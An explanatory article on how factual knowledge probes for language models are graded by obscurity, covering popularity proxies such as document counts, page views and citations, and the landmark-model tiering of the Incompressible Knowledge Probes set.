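# Grading factual questions for language models by obscurity, and why models write mostly easy ones

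## What is a knowledge probe, and why grade it by obscurity?

A knowledge probe is a short factual question with one checkable answer, which a researcher asks a language model to find out whether it has stored that fact. One example is "What is the capital of Norway?" Another is "Into what body of water does the Bolshaya Khopa flow?", about a river in the Arkhangelsk region of Russia that flows into the Soyana. Nearly every language model gets the first one right, and even the strongest mostly miss the second. Neither question takes any cleverness, but far more texts mention the answer to the first. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how obscure the questions are, so anyone measuring how much a model knows has to decide how obscure to make them.

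### How facts get into a model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, adjustable numbers that run to many billions in a large model. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is trained on an enormous body of text. At each point the training software compares the model's prediction with the word that follows, then adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more probable next time. The model learns facts through these adjustments. It can continue "The founding year of Hunan Normal University is" correctly only if its parameters encode the date 1938 in some form, which they come to do after enough repetitions.

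Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this process under controlled conditions. They invented people, gave each a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthdate, a university and an employer, and trained small models on their biographies. They tested the models on each person using sentence patterns the models had not seen for that person, so repeating a memorised sentence would not help. The models first learned general statistics, such as which universities are common, until they did as well as possible without knowing anything about any individual. Progress then stopped for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The models began to link individual names to their attributes only after this period.

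Drawing on earlier studies, Zucchet and colleagues describe recall in such a model as similar to a lookup. An early layer combines the parts of the name. Later layers use the name as a key to retrieve what the parameters store about that person, and a layer near the end selects the attribute the sentence requires.

A model seldom learns a fact from one encounter. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts into a model's training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each encounter raised the probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, add that a fact's expected effect on training updates is proportional to its frequency in the text, so updates from more common material can overwrite what the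 model learned from a rare fact. Consistent with this, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. But *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and which it forgets, and suggested that the timing of a fact's first appearance and the form in which texts mention its subject may also matter.

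### Asking and marking

Probing goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues. They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly a model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap. Their test set, LAMA, took many of its facts from Wikidata, a public database. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) lists LAMA among the earliest and most widely used tests of its kind. Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because rewording a sentence sometimes produced a correct answer that the first wording had missed.

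Today's probes are ordinary questions that the model must answer closed-book, meaning from its stored knowledge, without search or documents. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such set, OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions. Each question must have a single answer that will not change, so a writer has to ask "which city" rather than "where". Two people found the answer independently, and the question stayed in the set only if they agreed. A second language model grades each response by comparing it with the agreed answer.

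One question in SimpleQA is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer in the key is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, and so is one that names both men. "I don't know" counts as "not attempted", meaning a refusal. Wei and colleagues reviewed 300 of the judge's decisions and disagreed with two. They also checked 1,000 questions and estimated that about 3% had problems, so the key was a little less reliable than the judge.

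Refusals need their own category because they make scores hard to interpret. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. In the closed-book results of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both answered about 16% of the questions correctly. But GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the questions and was right on half of those it attempted, while Grok 4 Fast declined 14% and was right on 18% of those it attempted.

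### The long tail

A small number of facts are repeated very often in text, but most facts appear in only a few texts each. These rarer facts are called the long tail. Badhe and colleagues describe the distribution of information in web text as roughly Zipfian, meaning that the frequency of the r-th most common fact is roughly proportional to 1/r.

Suppose a body of text contains 10,000 distinct facts, and the most common one appears 10,000 times. The tenth fact then appears 1,000 times, the hundredth 100 times, the thousandth 10 times, and the last one once. The total is about 97,900 mentions. The top 100 facts, 1% of the total, account for 53% of the mentions. The 9,000 facts below rank 1,000, 90% of the total, account for only 23.5%, or between two and three mentions each on average. Real text is far larger and follows the law only approximately, but it is lopsided in the same way.

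Two ways of drawing a fair sample of questions from this text sound reasonable but produce very different tests. If we pick mentions at random and ask about the fact each one states, about 23.5% of the questions will come from the 9,000 rare facts. If we instead list each fact once and pick from the list at random, 90% of the questions will be about rare facts.

The choice can hide a large difference between models. Let models A and B both answer 98% of questions about common facts. On rare facts A manages 60% and B only 15%. Their overall scores depend on the mix:

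| Share of rare questions | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.2% | 96.3% | 0.9 |
| 23.5% (picking mentions) | 89.1% | 78.5% | 10.6 |
| 50% | 79.0% | 56.5% | 22.5 |
| 90% (picking facts) | 63.8% | 23.3% | 40.5 |

The gap is always 45 points multiplied by the share of rare questions. In a 200-question test with four rare ones, A would lead B by fewer than two questions on average, and chance could easily erase that lead. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the two models know about the same amount.

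Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) note in *SimpleQA Verified* that TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard tests from the late 2010s, no longer distinguish between leading models. Questions that many people want answered tend to concern popular subjects, so when Cheng and colleagues built a test from user interest, they chose the least frequent of the eligible topics and kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed. Such filtering helps distinguish between strong models, but weak models may all score near zero. To avoid this, the SimpleQA team swapped an older model into their question-screening panel late in the process, so that some easier questions would get through and smaller models could answer some correctly.

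Grading by obscurity avoids having to choose, because it sorts the questions into tiers of similar rarity or difficulty and scores each tier separately. A and B then both score 98% on the common tier, while A scores 60% on the rare tier and B scores 15%, regardless of how many questions each tier holds.

### Stored facts and answers that a model can work out

All this assumes that rarity makes a question hard, which is true only when the answer can't be worked out from a rule. "What is 4,817 plus 2,936?" may never have appeared in any document, but a model that can add will still get it right. Chemists name compounds by published rules, so a model that has learned the rules can name a molecule that no text mentions. Such rules take little room to store and cover any number of cases, whereas a model has to store each university's founding year separately because it can't work the year out.

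Kalai and colleagues similarly distinguish facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from arbitrary ones, such as birthdays. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. They show that errors on such arbitrary facts follow from the statistics of training. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

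A probe set should include only questions that test stored facts. If a model could work out answers by arithmetic or from naming rules, an obscure question could be easy, and the obscurity tiers would no longer reflect difficulty. Scores would also rise whenever models got better at reasoning, even if they had stored nothing new.

Keeping the two kinds apart takes care. Some LAMA questions can be guessed from a name alone, since an Italian-sounding name, for example, suggests an Italian birthplace. *K-Adapter* (2020) describes a stricter version of the set, LAMA-UHN, which leaves such questions out. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that the accuracy of BERT, a Google model from 2018, on LAMA's questions about births and deaths fell from 11.4% to 5.7% under the stricter version, so BERT had probably guessed a good share of its right answers from names. Newer sets also contain questions that test more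 than recall. Haas and colleagues classified 3.7% of their 1,000 questions as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as taking several steps. One is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which a model can get by subtracting one birth year from the other.

However, many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this also helps with facts that no one could work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found that it raised accuracy even on simple one-step questions. In one experiment, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times. Accuracy on the SimpleQA Verified questions still rose, from 20.6% to 26.2%. The repeated sentence contains no derivation, so the extra computation must have helped the model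 recall something it had already stored. Real reasoning raised accuracy further, largely because it brought up related facts that led to the answer. A fact such as a founding year therefore still counts as stored if a model recalls it only after reasoning.

A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the model lacks the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions (which band played its first gig at this club, and at which club did this band play its first gig). By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Popular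 and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall, so a low score on obscure questions can reflect poor recall as well as missing facts. Developers probably favour Wikipedia in training, however, so storage is probably much patchier for facts that appear only elsewhere.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

The fullest recent example of a graded set is Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP), which Bojie Li of Pine AI released in April 2026 and revised in July. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from T1, which includes a question about the capital of Norway, to T7, which includes one about the Bolshaya Khopa. Li assigned the tiers by testing the questions on six models of increasing capability. "Incompressible" facts are those that no rule can replace, so they take up room in a model's parameters. Li hoped to use them to estimate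 the size of models whose makers keep it secret. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. The July revision stops deducting points for wrong answers and leaves 89 doubtful questions out of the scoring. The size estimates for the leading closed models proved fragile, but one result held up in all of Sturb and LawrenceC's checks. Among openly available models of equal size, newer ones recall the IKP facts no better than older ones, even though scores on tests of skills such as coding have climbed. This is what one would expect if the questions test stored facts.

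Anyone building a set of this kind has to decide how to grade obscurity and who will write the hard questions. Grading is difficult because outsiders cannot count how often a fact appears in the training text of most commercial models. A language model can write thousands of quiz questions, but without outside records it must take both the questions and the answers from its own memory, and the hardest tiers need facts that models have not memorized.

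## How can one tell how rare a fact is?

The most direct measure of a fact's rarity would be the number of a model's training texts that state it. Outsiders cannot get this number for most commercial models, and it is hard to get even when the training text is public, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Researchers therefore use a popularity proxy, which is easier to count and which they assume rises and falls with that number. The closest proxies are counts of relevant documents in the model's own training text. Wikipedia page views and citation counts are less direct because they come from outside that text.

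### Counting documents that mention both halves of a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied models whose makers had published the training text. A short factual question usually connects two things. For example, "In what city was the poet Dante born?" connects Dante to Florence. A document that mentions both may well state the fact, but one that mentions only Dante almost certainly doesn't.

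They first ran entity linking, in which software decides which person, place or thing each name refers to, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same man. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then linked the questions and answers of TriviaQA and Natural Questions in the same way, picked out the main entity in each question and answer, and counted the documents that contained both. They discarded questions with a count of zero because they thought the software had probably made a mistake, so their results don't cover facts that never appear in the text.

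Accuracy rose steeply with the number of documents that mentioned both entities. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The trend also held for smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo family, and on the Natural Questions dataset.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are harder in some other way by looking at the accuracy of people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both entities of any sampled question (about 30%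 of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had started with many documents, but the difference was small on questions that had started with few, where both models did badly. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that alone would not explain why the loss was concentrated in the well-documented questions. The experiment is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, though it doesn't measure how much each extra document adds.

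The counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% contained nothing useful. At that rate, a count of 300 might include about 100 documents that give the answer.

Still, counting pairs worked better than counting either entity alone. Across all questions, the number of documents mentioning the question's entity also tracked accuracy, as did the number mentioning the answer's. But among questions where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither single count was related to accuracy, which makes them unreliable for obscure questions, where a grader most needs a good measure. The single counts probably seemed to work overall because famous entities appear alongside many others.

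When a model's training text is private, document counts from public text may still help grade how rare a fact is. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts across five public collections and found that they ranked the TriviaQA questions in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. (A correlation of 1 means two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) A fact that is rare in one large body of English text is usually rare in the others. But these collections were assembled by 2022, and a company may train on licensed or machine-written text that resembles none of them.

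### Counts in open training text since 2025

More recent studies have mostly used OLMo, a family of models whose full training text is public. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* counted the documents containing both the subject and the object of each of 1,197 facts. Across 12 languages, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model recalled the fact.

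That probability is an average over many facts, and predicting whether the model will recall a single fact is harder. In the same study, the cut-off that best separated recalled English facts from the rest was 108 documents containing both the fact's subject and its object. Predicting recall at or above that cut-off was right 82% of the time, but the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so predicting recall every time would have done nearly as well. Only seven of the errors were rare facts that the model knew. The other 200 or so were facts that met the cut-off but that the model got wrong.

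There is no single number of documents above which a model knows a fact. The best cut-off varied by language, from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. One reason is that a model can carry a fact over from English. Another is that names like "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so a search for them doesn't distinguish English documents from French ones.

Searching for exact strings causes part of the trouble. *LMEnt* gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team also called "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". A search for the full name misses those mentions, while a search for "Buffalo" also returns articles about the city. The LMEnt researchers labelled mentions throughout the English Wikipedia using its hyperlinks, entity linking and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. More than 97% of the passages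 they retrieved this way mentioned the right entity, whereas string searches became less accurate as they retrieved more passages, falling as low as 27%.

Labelling 3.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) took five days on eight high-end processors. The training text of OLMo 3, a later model, has 7.4 trillion tokens. Labelling it at the same speed would take about 28 years, which is why most people still search for strings.

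String counts can be too low or too high. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted exact copies of sentences with Infini-gram, an index that finds any sequence of words in a huge text. A copy with a curly quotation mark or a different line break doesn't match, so the count is a minimum. The count also leaves out text from the final stage of OLMo 2's training, which the index does not cover. Counts of names can be too high because different things can share a name.

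Counting how often two names appear together, even accurately, does not measure how often a text states the fact that links them. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) applied a stricter rule than Kandpal and colleagues, requiring subject and object to appear in the same sentence. But that rule would still count "Dante never returned to Florence" as a mention of the fact that he was born there.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models on the most frequent entities in their training text and on entities whose names appeared there exactly once, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 87% on the frequent entities and 54% on the others. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 92% and 68%. The scores on the rare entities are surprisingly high, given how quickly a model forgets a fact it has seen only once. Some of the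 score may come from ruling out implausible options, and some of the rare entities may also appear in the text under another spelling. Models would probably do worse on the same facts if they had to produce the answer rather than choose it.

### Page views

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured rarity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page instead of using the training text. Anyone can look up this number easily, and doing so requires only the question, whereas a count of pairs requires the answer too. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, covering 16 kinds of relation such as author, director and country, and put each subject into a handwritten question template. The resulting dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from famous to barely known.

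The best model tested on PopQA, a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered about 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least-viewed subjects. Within most kinds of relation, accuracy rose with page views. The correlation was about 0.4 for the GPT-3 model and 0.1 for one of the smallest models. These correlations look low partly because each answer is either right or wrong, so even a clear trend leaves a lot of scatter. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and hardly depended on popularity, probably because a name often reveals the country.

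A later, much smaller model shows a similar pattern. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided subjects into three bands by page views and found that LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, recalled 5% of facts about subjects in the lowest band and 52% in the highest.

The open corpora make it possible to check whether page views reflect the training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in OLMo 3's training text, under any of their names. They first had a language model remove names that were too ambiguous, such as "us", a listed alias of the United States. They compared the counts with page views up to the end of 2024, when the training text ends, because later news could raise a subject's page views without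 affecting its count. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 across the five types.

Among the rarest entities, however, the correlation averaged only 0.10, and for places it was slightly below zero. The study's design exaggerates the contrast. For each type, Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent entities from a larger sample. A proxy can score well overall just by telling the two groups apart, so 0.76 probably overstates how well page views track rarity. Counts vary less within one group, which tends to lower any correlation, so 0.10 may understate it. Even so, it would be risky to rank rare subjects by page views, which seem much better at separating famous subjects from obscure ones.

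Asking the model itself worked a little better. Mozafari and colleagues showed OLMo pairs of entities, asked which was more popular, and combined its choices into a ranking. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ranking's correlation with the counts was 0.80 overall and 0.31 among the rarest entities.

Other checks disagree about how good a measure page views are. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that models assign to an entity's name without any context, and found an average rank correlation of 0.70 across 22 models. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared them with how often names appeared in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and found only 0.35. The second figure may be due as much to the counting as to page views. The search found the name of the sports broadcaster ESPN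 only once in that sample of roughly 100 million tokens, so it probably missed mentions.

### Head, torso and tail

Page views and similar figures give each subject a popularity score, but a test needs groups. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranks all entities of one type from most to least popular and divides them into three groups. The head consists of the top entities that together account for the first third of all popularity, the torso of those that account for the second third, and the tail of the rest.

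In the previous section's imaginary text of 10,000 facts, the rule would put 14 facts in the head, 368 in the torso and 9,618 in the tail, although each group accounts for about a third of the mentions.

Real data can be even more lopsided. Sun and colleagues measured popularity by traffic, such as views or votes, where they could, and otherwise by how many facts or works a database lists for the entity. On the film site IMDb, 767 titles made up the head, 4,113 the torso, and more than 7.5 million, or 99.94%, the tail. They wrote 18,171 questions, split equally among the three groups, and tested 16 models on them. The table shows the percentage of questions that two of those models, both from 2023, answered correctly.

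| Model and subject area | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all questions | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4, films | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4, books | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4, academic | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4, general knowledge | 47.6 | 36.5 | 27.3 |
| Llama 2 (70B), all questions | 16.2 | 13.2 | 6.1 |

Overall accuracy falls from head to tail, as expected, but GPT-4 did better on the tail of general knowledge than on the head of academic subjects. The rule divides each type of entity separately, so "head" means popular among scholars or popular among films, and the amount written about each may differ greatly. The tail also includes both a film just below the torso and one that almost nobody has voted on, and a single score for both hides how much they differ in obscurity. The rule works well for comparing groups within one subject area but less well as a common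 scale across areas.

### Sitelinks and citations

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (IKP), compared several proxies for a fact's rarity with the recognition rate, his term for how often the models he tested answered IKP questions correctly. For the 557 questions drawn from Wikidata, the recognition rate had a correlation of 0.50 with sitelinks, the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on the subject. For 78 of these questions he also had English page views, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the recognition rate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, so sitelinks accounted for about 25% and page views for about 60%. When Li included both in the same calculation, sitelinks added essentially nothing.

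That makes sense, since a town can have short articles in thirty languages without anyone writing much about it in English. However, Li's 0.77 is not comparable with the 0.4 from PopQA. He averaged over many models, which removes much of the scatter, and used only 78 questions. He also chose entities from different bands of popularity, and a wide spread tends to raise a correlation.

IKP's other large group of questions is about 345 computer scientists. The questions ask the model for each person's field and for a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Here Li used citations and the h-index, which is the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Together they explained about 35% of the variation in recognition, almost exactly as much as citations alone.

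Researchers with few citations nearly always had low recognition rates, and none with fewer than 50 citations had a rate above 15%. Many citations did not guarantee high recognition, though, and researchers with over 10,000 averaged only 59%. One with about 24,000 citations had a rate of 18%, while another with 318, connected with the file-sharing system IPFS, had a rate of 69%. Li suggests that people who write widely used software are named in tutorials, documentation and blog posts, whereas people who write papers are named mostly in bibliographies.

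A researcher's name also affects recognition. At similar citation counts, researchers with common East Asian names had a recognition rate of 22.6%, compared with 44.6% for those with distinctive names. A shared name makes it harder for a model to connect a fact to the right person, and it also makes citation counts a less reliable proxy. Li found that OpenAlex, the database of scholarly works he used, had credited some unrecognised researchers with the citations of a namesake in another field, which made them look famous.

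In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. They estimated how obscure each topic was from the number of works on it in OpenAlex. The counts ranged from 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas to about 1.2 million for climate change. For 16 models of known size, the number of parameters explained 42% of the variation in reference quality, and the number of works explained another 18%. In their fitted curve, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as multiplying the number of works by 1,600.

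Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the number of works on a topic doesn't show whether they repeat the same facts or report different ones. A thousand papers make a finding common if they all repeat it, but not if each reports a different finding.

They also counted citations to the real papers that the models named. The median was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion, so larger models named more obscure papers. This qualifies Mallen and colleagues' 2022 conclusion that size mainly helps with popular subjects. However, the models chose which papers to name and probably named the best-known ones first, so the median of 806 is not the limit of what the larger model knows.

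### Famous subjects with obscure facts

Most of these proxies measure how common a question's subject is. *RPDR* (2026), a study of how to answer long-tail questions with the help of search, defines them as questions whose subject appears less often than some threshold. By that definition, no question about the Eiffel Tower is long-tail, even one about the weight of its paint.

Li's data show how misleading this can be. He grouped questions by how many sitelinks their entities had and compared those asking for a name with those asking for a year, usually the year of founding or opening.

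| Sitelinks | Questions | Name recognised | Year recognised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 0.299 | 0.259 | 0.040 |
| 6–15 | 127 | 0.614 | 0.533 | 0.081 |
| 16 or more | 39 | 0.728 | 0.473 | 0.255 |

Name and year questions are almost equally hard for obscure entities, but for prominent ones, models know the name far more often than the year. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts name a famous bridge, but only a small fraction of them mention when it opened. The last row rests on just 39 questions, so the apparent drop in year recognition from 0.533 to 0.473 could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that extra fame helped a great deal with names but did not visibly help with years.

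The kind of entity also matters. Li compared recognition with what sitelinks would predict. Recognition was about 0.20 higher than predicted for the founding years of journals and 0.12 higher for those of universities, but 0.22 lower for the opening years of bridges and 0.31 lower for the founding years of places. A town's name appears in weather reports, football results and train timetables, but its founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article.

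Li attributes the result for journals to citations, which repeat a journal's name alongside a year. But that year is when the article appeared, which is usually not the year the journal began. Citations also give volume numbers, and if a journal that publishes one volume a year reached volume 45 in 1998, its first volume came out in 1954. A model that has seen enough citations might therefore work out the founding year, or at least narrow it down, even if no text stated it. If so, some of these questions test inference as well as recall. Journal names were also about 0.22 easier than predicted, so part of the advantage may apply to journals in general and have little to do with their dates.

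Also measuring how common each type of fact is may not fix the problem. Sun and colleagues separated common from rare relations in the general-knowledge part of their test. GPT-4 scored 42.9% on the common relations (head and torso together) and 36.8% on the rare ones, but ChatGPT scored higher on the rare relations (22.3%) than on the common ones (18.6%). A relation can be common in a database even if people seldom write about it for a particular subject.

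### Effective mention frequency

Li proposes that all these results reflect one quantity, which he calls effective mention frequency. It is the number of training documents that state the fact in a retrievable form and link it to the name used in the question. This would explain why page views measure rarity better than sitelinks, why a bridge's name is easier to recall than its opening year, and why a researcher with a common name is harder to recognise than an equally cited one with a distinctive name.

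The idea is plausible, and the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues supports the general principle behind it. But Li inferred effective mention frequency from the pattern of right and wrong answers rather than measuring it. The reasoning risks being circular, because we could conclude that many texts state journal dates from the fact that models get them right, and then use that conclusion to explain why models get them right. Avoiding this requires an independent count of the statements. With an open corpus, researchers could take a sample of towns and bridges, count the documents that give each founding or opening year, and check whether the counts predict recall better than page views do. They would have to read or reliably classify the documents, since two names, or a name and a year, often appear together for some other reason.

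Without such counts, a test-maker can use proxies to find questions that are probably obscure, but can't use them to determine how hard any one question is. Li used page views and citation counts in roughly this way to gather his harder questions, then set the final tiers by how six landmark models answered.

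## How are questions sorted into tiers by testing them on models?

IKP sorts questions into tiers using a fixed series of six landmark models, ranging from a very small model to one of the strongest available when Li built the set.

### The landmark procedure

Number the landmarks from 1, the weakest, to 6, the strongest. For each question, Li's procedure amounts to four steps:

1. Put the question to all six landmarks closed-book, and have another language model compare each response with the answer key.
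2. If any landmark is right while a stronger one is wrong, drop the question.
3. If all six are wrong, put the question in T7.
4. Otherwise, put it in the tier of the weakest landmark that is right.

A T4 question is therefore one that landmark 4 answers correctly and landmark 3 does not. Three invented questions show how this works:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
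| A | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | T3 |
| B | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | T7 |
| C | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | dropped |

Without the second step, question C would belong in both T2 and T4, because landmarks 2 and 4 each answer it correctly while the landmark just before gets it wrong. Six landmarks can produce 64 patterns of right and wrong answers, but only seven remain, one for each tier.

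Li calls the second step a monotonicity filter, because it keeps only questions on which accuracy never falls as the landmark models get stronger. The filter removed about 15% of the candidates. He reasons that a question is probably faulty if a weak model gets it right and a strong one gets it wrong. The wording may be ambiguous, there may be more than one defensible answer, or the judge may have made a mistake.

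The table gives the landmark for each tier and one real question from that tier. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Google makes Gemini.

| Tier | Weakest landmark that is right | Parameters | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | In what year was the Meiji Constitution promulgated? | 1889 |
| T2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? | Edward Elgar |
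| T3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | In what year was the Battle of Hastings fought? | 1066 |
| T4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? | 1980 |
| T5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 1 trillion | In what year was State Polytechnic of Indramayu founded? | 2014 |
| T6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | In what year was Museu da Misericórdia founded? | 2006 |
| T7 | none | – | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill located? | Canada |

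### A famous battle in the third tier

The question about the date of the Battle of Hastings is in T3, which under the landmark rule means that Qwen 2.5 7B got it wrong. A model one-fifteenth the size correctly answered the question about the year of the Meiji Constitution, Japan's first modern constitution. This looks odd because the date of Hastings is one of the best known in English history, and far more English texts must mention it than the Japanese date. Grading by page views would have put the battle among the easiest questions.

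Alibaba may have trained its models on more Asian history than a Western company would, or Qwen 2.5 7B may have answered wrongly on the one attempt that counted. Either way, a question's tier depends on how particular models answered it, and four of the six landmarks belong to the Qwen family. Using other landmarks would put some questions in different tiers.

On average, tested difficulty and rarity rise together. Among IKP's computer scientists, the median citation count falls from 6,859 in T3 to 325 in T7, and the rank correlation between citations and tier is −0.51. There are still many exceptions, and in some of them the tested tier is the better guide. For example, when a researcher shares a name with ten others, a test on models will reflect the added difficulty, which citation counts don't measure.

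A question's tested tier also depends on its exact wording, unlike the rarity of the fact it asks about. When Li added identifying details such as a country or a year to T7 candidates, about 30% of them moved down to T5. A wrong answer key can also put an easy question in T7.

Rarity is a poor guide to difficulty for students too, at least in multiple-choice exams. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compared how common the right option was in text, relative to the wrong ones, with the share of students who chose it, and found no overall correlation in exam questions on biopsychology and immunopharmacology. The comparison with language models is loose, because students learn from a course rather than from the whole body of text, and because tempting wrong options can make a question hard however common the right one is.

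Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall rare facts they have stored. A landmark model may therefore get a question wrong even though it has stored the answer. Reasoning can help models recall some of these answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16% on T6 without reasoning and 46% with it. If it were a landmark, the tiers would depend heavily on whether Li had turned on its reasoning.

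### Why landmarks do well on their own tiers

Using a model to sort the questions also distorts that model's score. Suppose there are 400 obscure questions that none of the weaker landmarks could answer. Models A and B can each answer 200 of them, including 150 that both can answer. If A is the last landmark, the 200 questions it answers correctly form the top tier, where A scores 100% and B scores 75%. The other 200 go into the tier that no landmark could answer, where A scores 0% and B scores 25%. If B were the last landmark instead, these scores would be reversed, even though neither model had changed.

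IKP's results show this pattern around its strongest landmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On T5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 score almost the same, at 97% and 95%. On T6, which consists of questions Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, Gemini scores 94% and GPT-5.5 only 67%. GPT-5.5 does better on T7, the questions Gemini missed, scoring 20% to Gemini's 11%.

For this reason, Li leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro out of his size estimates. He also leaves out the rest of the Gemini 3 family, because related models tend to know the same facts, so their T6 scores are probably inflated too. Sturb and LawrenceC raised the same concern. The April version included these models and put Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 41 trillion parameters, roughly four times the highest estimate for any other company's model. That estimate was so high partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro was a landmark model.

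The other landmarks benefit in the same way. With reasoning on, Kimi K2.5 scores 92% on T5, the tier it defines, compared with 84% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but on T6 it scores 21% compared with DeepSeek's 46%. The five open landmarks are also among the 93 models that Li used to relate scores to size. When he predicted each model's size from a fit that excluded that model, the overall fit was almost unchanged, so it doesn't seem to depend on the landmarks.

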